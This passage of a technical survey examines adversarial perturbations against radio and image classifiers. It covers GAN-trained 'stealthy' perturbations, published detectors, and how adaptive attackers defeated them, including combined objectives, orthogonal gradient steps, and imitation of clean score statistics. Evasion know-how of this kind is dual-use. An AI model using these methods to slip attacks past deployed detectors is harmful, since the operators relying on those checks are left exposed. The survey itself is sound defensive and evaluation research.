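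These proofs show what can happen, but a trained generator need not behave this way. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposed a way to check, based on the birthday paradox. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a sample of about $\sqrt N$ will probably contain a duplicate. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that batches of about 400 generated face images contained near-duplicates at least half the time, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces. A generator that produces one face 10% of the time but is otherwise very varied would also fail the test, though that repetition would also be a flaw. Researchers could run the same check on a perturbation generator's raw outputs. The check would be harder for a receiver, because channel noise makes even identical perturbations look different.

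A larger discriminator can represent more differences, but it needs more training samples to generalize to new ones. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) studies this trade-off and notes that practical discriminators lack the unlimited capacity that proofs about GANs usually assume. The shortage of samples constrains an attacker who imitates Gaussian noise less than someone who generates photographs, because a computer can produce as much Gaussian noise as training requires.

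A discriminator's output does sometimes reflect the true distance between distributions. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes work by Bai and colleagues in 2018 on discriminators designed to suit particular generators. If some generator can produce the natural distribution exactly, the neural net distance then approximates the Wasserstein distance. This is of limited help here because the small networks in the radio experiments were not designed this way, and two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance but still easy to tell apart.

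### Information that the discriminator never receives

A discriminator, however large, cannot detect a difference in variables it does not receive. For instance, a discriminator that receives only the perturbation cannot detect any correlation between the perturbation and the signal.

The training discriminator also evaluates perturbations one at a time, so it can miss features they share. Once Bahramali and colleagues added a reward for distance between consecutive perturbations, averaging over pilots no longer weakened the attack. They knew about this weakness because they had tested that defence. The reward does not directly control other shared features, such as how pairs of values vary together.

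The defender can also monitor the target classifier, since the attack must change its behaviour to succeed. Suppose a wireless decoder normally gets 1% of known pilot messages wrong, but 20% under attack. If errors are independent, a receiver that raises an alarm after four or more errors in 50 pilots would miss about 0.6% of attacks and raise false alarms about 0.2% of the time. Changing the perturbation's waveform would defeat this test only if it also reduced the errors. But the test cannot distinguish an adversarial perturbation from ordinary interference or a bad channel.

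A perturbation can also be easier to detect inside a model than in the input. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) studies models that convert images, text and other data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for related items. An attacker perturbs an input so that its embedding matches a chosen target. The paper applied four standard anomaly detectors to the embeddings. These flag points that are unusually far from their neighbours or do not fit the pattern of the rest. Using 100 reference points, they effectively detected existing attacks. Those attacks were not trained against a discriminator, but an attack trained against one that receives only the input could leave the same trace in the embeddings.

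### Tests with independent detectors

There is little evidence from independent detectors for discriminator-trained perturbations, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Jiang and colleagues relied on waveforms and Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues plotted clean and perturbed waveforms and concluded from their near overlap that "the covertness can be guaranteed". But the perturbation in that plot was as strong as the noise, so a receiver given the messages and the noise level could detect the extra power almost without error after 37 messages (259 numbers).

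Chen and colleagues also argue that their perturbations are harder to detect because the generator turns only five random numbers into seven outputs. This probably makes them easier to detect, because the outputs occupy only a thin part of the space that Gaussian noise fills. Channel noise blurs the difference but does not necessarily remove it.

The NetDiffuser attack on network traffic did face two independent detectors, but it uses a diffusion model instead of a discriminator.

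Steganography offers older and more direct evidence, because researchers there routinely test hidden messages with separate detectors. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) lists detectors' error rates for several systems, where 0.5 means guessing:

| System | Detector | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| SGAN | Defined by the system's own designers | 0.49 |
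| ASDL-GAN | Xu's Net, a separate neural network | 0.27 |
| ASDL-GAN | A classifier using hand-designed image statistics | 0.26 |
| UT-SCA-GAN | A classifier using hand-designed image statistics | 0.22 |

Only one system reduced its detector to guessing, and it was the only one tested on a detector from its own designers. The systems hide messages in different ways, so the choice of detector may explain only part of the difference in results. The survey also describes a method, SWE, that was more secure when the defender had no SWE images to train on. A detector trained directly on SWE images detected them well.

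*SteganoGAN* (2019) reports a test between these two extremes, in which the defender knows the algorithm that produced the generator but not the generator's weights. Several copies of the system were trained, and 1,000 images were produced with each. A detector was then trained on images from an increasing number of copies, starting with one, and tested on images from a copy it had never encountered. The paper concludes that detection would be difficult without the exact weights. A radio defender who reads about an attack and trains a copy would be in the same position, while one who records many perturbed signals from the actual attacker would be in a better one.

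### Training against several discriminators

An attacker can train against several discriminators to try to prepare for different detectors. *Stealth Signals* does this to hide a transmission from up to five monitoring receivers. Its generator minimises the average of the discriminators' losses plus a term for decoding errors at the intended receiver.

The paper compares this generator with one trained against a single discriminator that represents an average receiver, and with a transmitter that adds artificial noise. Each cell below lists the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

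| Monitoring receivers | Several discriminators | One discriminator | Artificial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% / 5% | 9% / 7% | 15% / 10% |
| 4 | 7% / 6% | 11% / 8% | 18% / 12% |
| 5 | 8% / 7% | 13% / 9% | 22% / 15% |

The paper counts a test case as a success if no receiver's detection probability exceeds 10%. By this measure, training with several discriminators succeeded in 92%, 89% and 87% of cases, compared with 85%, 78% and 72% for training with one. But a receiver that never raises an alarm has a detection probability of 0, so a case can count as a success just because the receivers are inactive. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates is more informative. It was 1 percentage point with several discriminators, 2 to 4 with one, and 5 to 7 with artificial noise. Using several discriminators did help, but the receivers did little better than guessing against all three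 methods, so either all three hid the transmission well or the receivers were poor detectors.

The comparison may also have favoured the generator trained with several discriminators. It seems to have been tested against those same discriminators, since the paper mentions no separate ones, while the other generator was tested against receivers that appeared in its training only as an average.

A further experiment, in which each receiver retrained on the latest 500 signals after every 1,000 steps, comes closer to testing fresh discriminators. The average probability of "noise" that the receivers assigned to the transmissions fell from 0.98 to 0.92 over 5,000 steps, so they learned something. It is unclear how much, because the paper does not give the corresponding probability for pure noise. A receiver that labeled everything as noise would output close to 1, whereas the best possible discriminator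 would output 0.5 if the transmissions were perfectly hidden and as common as pure noise.

The five discriminators have different channels and noise levels, but they share one architecture and each classifies a single time slot. The result of Arora and colleagues suggests that adding discriminators of the same kind would help little in principle, because a generator that fools every discriminator of a given size also fools any five of them, as long as they receive the same data. In practice, several networks may still detect flaws that one misses. But to prepare for other kinds of detector, the attacker would need discriminators with different inputs: one for the perturbation alone, one for the whole signal, one for batches, and one for the classifier's outputs.

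Averaging the losses creates another problem, because the generator can achieve a low average loss even if one discriminator still detects its perturbations, and a defender needs only one detector that works. In the scenario with four receivers, one receiver had a twentieth of the usual noise, but the paper gives only the average detection rate for that scenario.

The basic method would carry over to an attack on a classifier, with an error term replacing the decoding term, but the attacker would be in a harder position. In *Stealth Signals*, the intended receiver has a secret key that the monitoring receivers lack, so it can respond to the signal in a way they cannot. An adversarial perturbation has to work on the defender's own classifier, and the defender can observe how that classifier responds.

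### A sound test of undetectability

A test should start with a finished generator at one fixed stealth weight. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes a suitable procedure, in which a fresh discriminator trains on one part of a held-out dataset and is scored on the other part together with newly generated samples. For perturbations, researchers should repeat this with several architectures, including some much larger than the original discriminator. They should also keep adding training samples, as in the *SteganoGAN* experiment, until detection stops improving.

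The same perturbations should then be tested on other kinds of detectors that were not used in training. A failed detection means little unless the detector is known to work. Each detector should also be run on perturbations from a generator trained with a stealth weight of 0, which it ought to catch, and on real Gaussian noise of the same power, to show how much of its success comes from the extra power alone.

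Researchers should report true positive rates at fixed, low false positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, because a useful detector can have low accuracy. A detector that catches 2% of perturbed signals and never raises a false alarm is only 51% accurate on equal numbers of perturbed and clean signals, but it can expose a constant jammer because it has many chances to catch it. Measuring low false positive rates requires many clean signals. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 clean signals, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%.

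Attack strength and detection rates have to be measured at the same stealth weight, power and channel conditions. Otherwise a paper can report the success rate of its strongest attack and the detection rate of its best-hidden one. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* combines the two by measuring attack success after detection. Suppose one attack fools the classifier 90% of the time but a detector catches 80% of its perturbations, while another fools it 50% of the time and the detector catches 10%. If detection and success are independent, the stronger attack succeeds undetected 18% of the time and the weaker one 45%. The comparison should also include Gaussian jamming at the same power, because a perturbation that causes no more errors than jamming gains nothing from its training.

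Finally, researchers should vary the number of signals the defender observes, for example from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. They have to reset the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate for the whole batch the same. They can then report how many signals a detector needs to reach a given detection rate, for example half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, both when every signal is perturbed and when only one in ten is.

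## How published detectors fared against attackers who knew them

Researchers who propose a detector usually report that it catches most perturbed inputs. In retests published between 2017 and 2021, other researchers attacked such detectors with full knowledge of how they worked, and detection rates nearly always collapsed.

### The detector's score in the attacker's objective

An attacker with a copy of the deployed detector can replace the discriminator loss in the objective with the detector's score, using a weight that serves the same purpose as the stealth weight. Unlike a discriminator, which is updated throughout training, the detector stays fixed while the attacker optimizes against it. The attacker can also run the detector on the result to check whether the attack succeeded.

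This approach needs a gradient, which is hard to get from detectors that round, count or use random numbers. Such detectors are not necessarily hard to evade, however. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes standard remedies, in which the attacker replaces a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, or averages the gradient over many random draws.

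### Ten detectors retested in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against up to three attackers. The first did not know a detector was running. The second knew everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it, but had to train a copy on other data and attack the copy.

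Carlini and Wagner used their own optimisation attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They measured how much longer the perturbation had to be to evade the detector as well. The table gives their results for six of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Extra length needed by the fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for perturbed inputs | 98.5% detected on MNIST | 10% |
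| Separate network that examines the image | 98% detected on MNIST | 13% |
| Network that examines the classifier's inner layers | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 34% |
| Density of similar training examples | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 86% on MNIST |
| Random changes to the classifier (dropout) | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 80% on MNIST; about five times the length on CIFAR-10 |
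| Blurring the image before classification | 80% of weak attacks stopped working | None |

Detectors that were trained networks did worst. To evade the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner treated it and the classifier as one larger classifier with an extra label, "perturbed", which it outputs whenever the detector flags an input. An attack that makes this larger classifier output any other wrong label fools both networks, and their attack succeeded every time.

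Results for the detector that examines inner layers also depended heavily on the attack used for testing. It detected 99% of perturbations from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it, it detected 81% and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean images.

Three detectors relied on principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies, sorted from the most variation to the least. Perturbed MNIST digits had unusually large values in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels near the edges of the images, which are almost always black in clean images and slightly brighter in perturbed ones. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, so the difference was a property of MNIST rather than of adversarial perturbations.

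A related defence gave the classifier only the first principal components of each image. With 25 components, the network was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784, but still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network with no defence. The remaining defence applied principal component analysis to the classifier's inner layers. Its first stage caught 62% of perturbed digits, with 37% false positives.

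The tenth detector was the batch test that Grosse and colleagues based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It had detected FGSM in batches of 50 digits, but it missed Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack in batches of 100 digits and even 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, although the attacker did nothing to evade it. The size of the perturbations probably explains much of the difference, since FGSM's could be up to 7.7 units long, while Carlini and Wagner's averaged about 2.

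The dropout detector held up best. It runs the classifier 30 times, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and flags an image if the output varies too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the combined classifier that had worked before, but the detector still caught 60% of the perturbed images. Evaluators who stopped there would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust.

But the attack had failed because the detector's uncertainty score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the other terms. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for perturbations that made many fixed copies of the randomised classifier give the same wrong label, which raised the success rate to 98%. A perturbation has to be stronger to work on many networks at once, much as it does when the attacker has never seen the network. They call dropout the only one of the ten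 detectors that they did not completely break, though the perturbed CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

They recommend that anyone proposing a detector test it with strong iterative attacks, show that an attacker who knows the detector fails, and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST and releasing the code, which the researchers behind seven of the ten detectors had not done. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed their radio tests two years later but tried them only on FGSM. Their results show that the tests can detect a crude attack, which is only a first step under these recommendations.

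### The noise-response test

In 2019, Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that measures how an image's class scores change when the defender adds noise. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran retested it that year in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, using CIFAR-10 and a classifier with 92.7% accuracy. They let the attacker change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The detector averaged the scores over 256 noisy copies of each image.

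Roth and colleagues had briefly discussed an informed attacker, who would look for perturbations that still work on average after noise is added. Hosseini and colleagues tried this attack. At one noise level, it cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 48.8%, with 5% false positives. At the highest noise level, the detection rate was still 88%.

They also built a stronger detector, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Its input is the class scores of the original image and the average scores of the noisy copies. It can learn any pattern in these numbers, not just a drift towards one class. When the noise was very weak, it caught 99.4% of ordinary perturbations, compared with 55.4% for the original test.

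Their next attack evaded both detectors by imitating the scores of clean images. For each label $t$, they computed the average scores of clean images that the classifier assigns to that label, both without noise ($\bar h_t$) and with noise ($\bar h'_t$). If $x'$ is the perturbed image, $h$ gives an image's scores and $\eta$ is noise, the attack minimises

$$\tfrac14\,\|h(x')-\bar h_t\|_2+\tfrac34\,\|h(x'+\eta)-\bar h'_t\|_2$$

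Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on these imitations, attacked it by adding its score to the attack's objective, and retrained it for 25 rounds. In each round they generated 1,000 images that targeted the current detector, then trained the detector on those and 1,000 clean images. The table gives the detection rates with 5% false positives, all at the same noise level.

| Detector | Attack | Detected |
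|---|---|---|
| Noise-response test | Ordinary | 99.9% |
| Noise-response test | Imitation of clean scores | 2.2% |
| Learned version | Ordinary | 100% |
| Learned version | Imitation of clean scores | 1.6% |
| Learned version trained on imitations | Imitation of clean scores | 62.7% |
| Learned version trained on imitations | Aimed at this detector | 1.7% |
| Learned version after 25 rounds of retraining | Imitation of clean scores | 83.1% |
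| Learned version after 25 rounds of retraining | Aimed at the final detector | 2.9% |

Retraining made the detector better at catching the older attack, but it hardly helped against a new attack on the final version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. By that comparison, the 2.9% result against the new attack is the test score, while the 83.1% result against the older attack resembles a score on training data.

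Several of these rates are below 5%, so the detectors flagged perturbed images less often than clean ones. The imitation attack aims for a label's average scores, but most clean images are some distance from that average. The perturbed images may therefore have looked too typical, which could be how the retrained detectors caught so many of them. An attacker might reduce this problem by aiming for the scores of one randomly chosen clean image instead.

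Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the statistics of class scores can't be used to detect adversarial perturbations. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, since they tested one detector design on one dataset, with a classifier that had no protection of its own. Still, the attacker has an advantage, because the detector bases its decision on only 20 numbers (ten class scores without noise and ten with it), and the attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values to control them.

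### Adaptive tests that were too weak

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of proposed defences that their designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr's team attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including some detectors, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

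Tramèr and colleagues didn't need new techniques to defeat the thirteen defences. In many cases, the designers had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without adapting it. Other designers had chosen an objective that did not measure success properly, so an attack could reach the lowest possible loss and still fail to fool the defence. Tramèr and colleagues put the noise-response test, one of the thirteen, in this second group.

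One method they found effective against many detectors resembles the imitation attack. The attacker picks a natural image with another label and perturbs the input until the classifier's inner layers respond to both in much the same way. A detector that relies on those layers then has little information for telling the perturbed input from a natural image.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate distinct ideas, so the sample is not random. They also don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Their main practical conclusion is that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A defender therefore can't run a standard set of attacks and treat survival as proof of robustness, and an attack may fail because it was poorly designed rather than because the detector is strong.

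Reporting each attack's success rate separately can also hide a detector's weaknesses. Suppose one attack evades a detector on half the images and another evades it on the other half. Each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

### Why a weighted sum can understate an attack

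An attacker who adds a detection term to the objective has to choose its weight. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found that this choice alone can make a detector look robust. The optimiser may keep changing an image to lower its detection score long after the image would have passed the detector, while the classifier still labels it correctly. The researchers call this perturbation waste.

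For example, suppose an attacker can use two units of perturbation and needs one to change the label and one to pass the detector. If $u$ units go to the label and $v$ to evasion, a simple objective is to maximize $u+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on evasion. The attacker then puts both units into the label when $\alpha$ is below 1, and both into evasion when it is above 1. The attack fails either way, although one unit on each would have succeeded. If each term stopped growing after one unit, any positive weight would lead to that even split.

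Real losses are curved, so the outcome is rarely this extreme. But the right weight can differ between images and even change during an attack on a single image.

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the weight altogether. At each step, their attack works on the label if the label is still right and on the detector otherwise. In a second version, it also removes the part of the step that would affect the other goal. If $a$ is the gradient for the current goal and $b$ the gradient for the other, the step follows

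$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b$$

which is perpendicular to $b$, so a small step leaves the other goal almost unchanged. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains of the step.

They retested four detectors for images, limiting pixel changes to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector, set to a 5% false positive rate, did not flag the image.

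| Detector | What it looks for | Success rate in the original evaluation | Success rate in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Resemblance to weaknesses planted in the classifier | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity in the classifier's layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image first | At most 9% | 93% |
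| SPAM | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With changes of up to 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attacks succeeded against all four detectors every time. The SPAM result is weaker evidence than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its original group of classifiers with a neural network. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the lower limit, their perpendicular steps succeeded only 37% of the time, while alternating between the goals succeeded 83% of the time. They warn against applying either method blindly.

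The same problem affects the stealth weight in generator training. AdvGAN's error term drops to zero once the wrong label has the highest score, but the discriminator loss keeps rewarding more natural-looking samples. In the two-unit example, capping only the label's reward gives the even split when $\alpha$ is below 1, but not above 1. A high stealth weight can therefore waste perturbation on hiding samples that already evade detection.

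This makes it harder to interpret the trade-off that Bahramali and colleagues found in their radio attack, which was much weaker at a stealth weight of 500 than at 50. Some of that loss may reflect a real conflict between causing errors and resembling noise, but a better training method might avoid some of it. The method of Bryniarski and colleagues can't be applied directly, because the discriminator keeps changing and no fixed threshold defines when a perturbation counts as hidden.

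Some radio detectors may look stronger than they are. Zhang and colleagues' transformer caught 68% of the stronger perturbations from an attack that followed both gradients at every step, but an attack that wasted less of its power might have evaded it more often.

### USAD and the attackers it faced

Carlini and Wagner defeated a batch test that applied the MMD to pixels. Later batch tests improved on it by applying the MMD to features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that these tests still mostly detect a shift in the average and can miss a change in spread. Their own detector, published in June, also tests batches but uses two statistics that measure spread.

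The variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the features are in a clean batch $X$ and a suspect batch $Y$. With a Gaussian kernel $k$, the spread of a batch with features $z_1,\dots,z_m$ is

$$V=1-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

and the statistic is $(V_X-V_Y)^2$.

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is closer to the noise-response test. The defender adds very weak noise to 200 copies of each image and computes the covariance matrix of the copies' features, which shows how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The statistic is the squared MMD between the matrices of the clean and suspect batches.

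USAD combines the two and accounts for how they vary on clean data. To set the threshold, the defender pools the two batches, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the statistic for each split. This keeps the false positive rate at about 5%.

USAD detected ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 every time from a batch of 10 images, with every image perturbed by up to 4 brightness levels. An MMD test on the same kind of features detected them 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector.

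| Statistic that the informed attacker tried to evade | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| PCD alone | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

These results are much better than most earlier detectors achieved against an informed attacker, but this attacker was allowed only five steps, while Hosseini and colleagues used 50. Each step could change a pixel by a fifth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all five steps went in the same direction. An attacker who has to satisfy two goals needs to correct earlier steps, and five steps leave little room for that.

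The objective may also have weakened the attack on USAD. As printed, it adds up the classification losses of all the images and subtracts the detector's statistic, with no weight to balance the two. The balance therefore depends on the scale of the statistic. VD can never exceed 1, while USAD divides by the small variations found in clean data and can become very large. USAD may also be harder to evade because suppressing one kind of trace makes the other more visible.

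In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report that USAD detected only 44.8% of batches of 50 images under a 200-step attack designed for it and based on Carlini and Wagner's method. PFD, a 2025 detector that judges images one at a time, caught none of the perturbed images under a similarly designed attack against it.

Unlike the first attack, the longer one looked for the shortest perturbation. Its perturbations averaged 0.072 in length, whereas a limit of 4 brightness levels allows up to 0.87 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Smaller perturbations are harder to detect even when the attack isn't designed to evade detection. In another comparison, VD alone caught 45% of batches from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Much of USAD's drop might therefore be due to the smaller perturbations, and the experiments don't show what an attacker could do with 200 well-balanced steps and the original limit.

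Detection also gets harder when the batch contains clean images. With 10 perturbed images among 50, and an attacker unaware of the detector, USAD raised an alarm 35% of the time, and VD alone did so 78% of the time.

### Full knowledge and the cost of evasion

Defenders can reply that an attacker with complete knowledge is a worst case and that few real attackers know that much. Hosseini and colleagues justify assuming such an attacker with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But the principle allows the defender to keep a key secret, and a detector's weights could serve as that key.

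Keeping a detector's weights secret gave little protection in the 2017 retests. When Carlini and Wagner attacked their own copy of the extra-class detector, 98% of the perturbations also fooled the original, and they were only 4% longer than those needed without the detector. For the dropout detector, 90% carried over, rising to 98% with perturbations 15% longer. An attacker needed only 5% of the training data to evade the density test. However, these attackers knew the type of detector and had suitable data to train on, which may not be true of a radio attacker who has never had access to the receiver.

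Detectors work better against attackers who don't know about them, but six of the ten were still significantly less effective than their designers believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. An attacker who trains a generator with a discriminator is in between, because they expect a detector but have to guess what it measures.

The other reply is that detectors make attacks harder even when they can't stop them. For images, the added difficulty is often too small to matter, because a perturbation can become several times longer before anyone sees it. For a radio attacker, the power needed grows with the square of the perturbation's length. A perturbation that is 10% longer needs only 0.8 dB more power, but one that is five times as long, as dropout required on CIFAR-10, needs 14 dB more, or 25 times the power.

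Increasing a perturbation's amplitude fivefold would raise it from −20 dB to −6 dB relative to the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, it would have 2.5 times the power of the noise, and a receiver that knows its noise level could easily detect the excess. A detector that the attacker can evade may therefore still be useful if evading it makes the attack detectable by a second test. However, the factor of five comes from small photographs and could be very different for radio signals.

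Computing time is less of an obstacle for attackers. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on a single graphics processor for their attacks on CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. The defender needs computing time for every input it checks, including the clean ones. The noise-response test ran the classifier on 256 noisy copies of each image, and USAD uses 200.

Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a way to monitor batches of inputs rather than filter single ones. They cite Florian Tramèr's result that detecting individual perturbed inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. When their test flags a batch, the operator can slow down the source, switch on more resource-intensive defences or ask a person to look.

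For that purpose, a detection rate of 44.8% may be enough. Suppose an operator tests ten batches of 50 images and acts only if at least three raise an alarm. If the batches are independent, this rule would catch about 90% of attacks and cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. It works only if the attacker perturbs all 500 images. An attacker who needs just a few errors could stop long before the tenth batch.

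## How defenders retrain detectors and classifiers against the generator

A detector that never changes gives the attacker a fixed target, so a defender may keep retraining the detector on perturbations made to evade it. A radio receiver can also try to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, or use a classifier trained to label perturbed signals correctly.

### Detectors trained against an informed attacker

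Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the middle layers of an image classifier that labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They froze the classifier's weights, so its labels for clean images stayed the same. They trained the detector on clean images and an equal number of perturbed copies. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every standard attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

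They then let the attacker target both networks. The attack takes small steps, and each step changes every pixel in proportion to

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{clf}})+w\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\text{det}})$$

Here $g_{\text{clf}}$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss for that pixel, and $g_{\text{det}}$ is the gradient of the detector's loss when the correct answer is "perturbed". The function sgn keeps only the sign, and $w$ sets the weight given to evading the detector. No pixel could change by more than one brightness level out of 255. With $w$ at 0.3 or 0.4, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than chance.

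To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and perturb each one with a probability of one half.
2. Compute each perturbation against the current detector, choosing $w$ at random.
3. Update the detector on the mixed batch, and repeat.

Metzen and colleagues saw a risk of "oscillation and unlearning" because the attack and the detector keep changing in response to each other, but training converged stably. The hardened detector was right more than 70% of the time for every value of $w$.

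A detector with 70% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images has a true positive rate 40 percentage points above its false positive rate. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, it flags 30% of clean images, which is far too many where attacks are rare.

The attack was also crude because its formula uses only the signs of the gradients, so the gradient with the larger weight always decides which way a pixel moves. With $w=0.3$, every pixel moves in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, by a full step if the detector's gradient agrees and by 0.4 of a step if it doesn't. The attack can't give up a little progress against the classifier at one pixel for a large gain against the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues later built attacks that balance the two goals better, so the hardened detector would probably do worse against a modern attack.

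Metzen and colleagues tested their hardened detector only on the kind of attack used to train it. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector of the same design with perturbations 34% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. After Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector for 25 rounds, it caught only 2.9% of the perturbations aimed at its final version. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a similarly trained detector resisted informed attackers, including on CIFAR-100, but those attacks used PGD, the same method that generated the training examples.

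Detectors also transfer unevenly between attacks. Metzen and colleagues trained one detector on a one-step gradient attack, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. It was right 89% of the time against that attack but only 61% against one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on all five attacks. In general, detectors worked better when trained on a stronger attack and tested on a weaker one. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a similar detector whose designers also found that training on one type of attack does not guarantee protection against others.

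*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concludes that a defender would have to train several detectors for different attacks and settings. Their false alarms would add up, so five detectors with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of clean inputs.

### Subtracting an estimate of the perturbation

A radio receiver can also use known pilot signals to estimate the perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues averaged the estimates from 10,000 pilots, and the average was accurate enough to remove a fixed perturbation completely.

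This works only if the perturbation arrives with the same phase at every pilot, because with random phases the average would be close to zero. Bahramali and colleagues train their attack with random phases, but the subtraction still worked, which suggests that the phase stayed constant while the receiver collected its pilots, or that the receiver corrected for it.

Against the generator, averaging stopped working once Bahramali and colleagues rewarded distance between consecutive perturbations. The reason is simple if the outputs are independent, have average power $P$ and have mean $m$. The expected squared distance between two of them is then

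$$\mathbb E\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|^2=2P-2\|m\|^2$$

This is largest when $m=0$, which leaves the receiver nothing to subtract.

But the reward doesn't guarantee variety. A generator that sent a single pattern $v$ half the time and $-v$ the other half would also have a mean of zero and earn the full reward. The receiver could still find $v$ by measuring which values in the remainders vary together, then remove that component from every signal, along with the small part of the legitimate signal that has the same shape. Bahramali and colleagues did not test a receiver that does this.

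They did compare three defenders with different knowledge, all of whom know the limit on the perturbation's power.

| Defender | Knows about the generator | Subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Nothing | The average of the pilot remainders | Weakens the attack, unless the generator trained with the distance reward |
| Structure-aware | Its design and training data, but not its weights | A perturbation from the defender's own generator | Makes the attack stronger |
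| Model-aware | Its design and weights | A perturbation from a copy of the attacker's generator | Removes the effect of the attack |

Bahramali and colleagues state in their preprint that the structure-aware defender increased the block error rate. If the attacker's perturbation and the one the defender subtracts both have power $P$ and their correlation is $\rho$, subtraction leaves a perturbation with power $2P(1-\rho)$. The defender therefore gains only if $\rho$ is above one half. Two separately trained generators probably produce nearly uncorrelated perturbations, so subtraction would roughly double the power.

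The same formula makes the model-aware result puzzling. Even with the attacker's weights, a defender needs the generator's random input to reproduce a particular perturbation. Bahramali and colleagues do not say whether the defender knows this input. Either it did, or the generator's outputs were much more alike than intended. Bahramali and colleagues consider this defender impractical anyway, because it can't learn the weights from pilot signals.

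They also report that, when the receiver used subtraction, the generator reduced modulation recognition accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23, while a fixed perturbation reduced it only to 0.67. This comparison exaggerates the generator's advantage. The receiver had a good estimate of the fixed perturbation, but against the generator it was apparently the structure-aware defender, whose subtraction lowers accuracy further. Accuracy stays above 0.40 in their plots for the attack without any defence, so a receiver that can't estimate the perturbation would do better to subtract nothing.

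### Training the classifier on perturbed signals

Adversarial training hardens the classifier itself. If $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss, the defender looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\,\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

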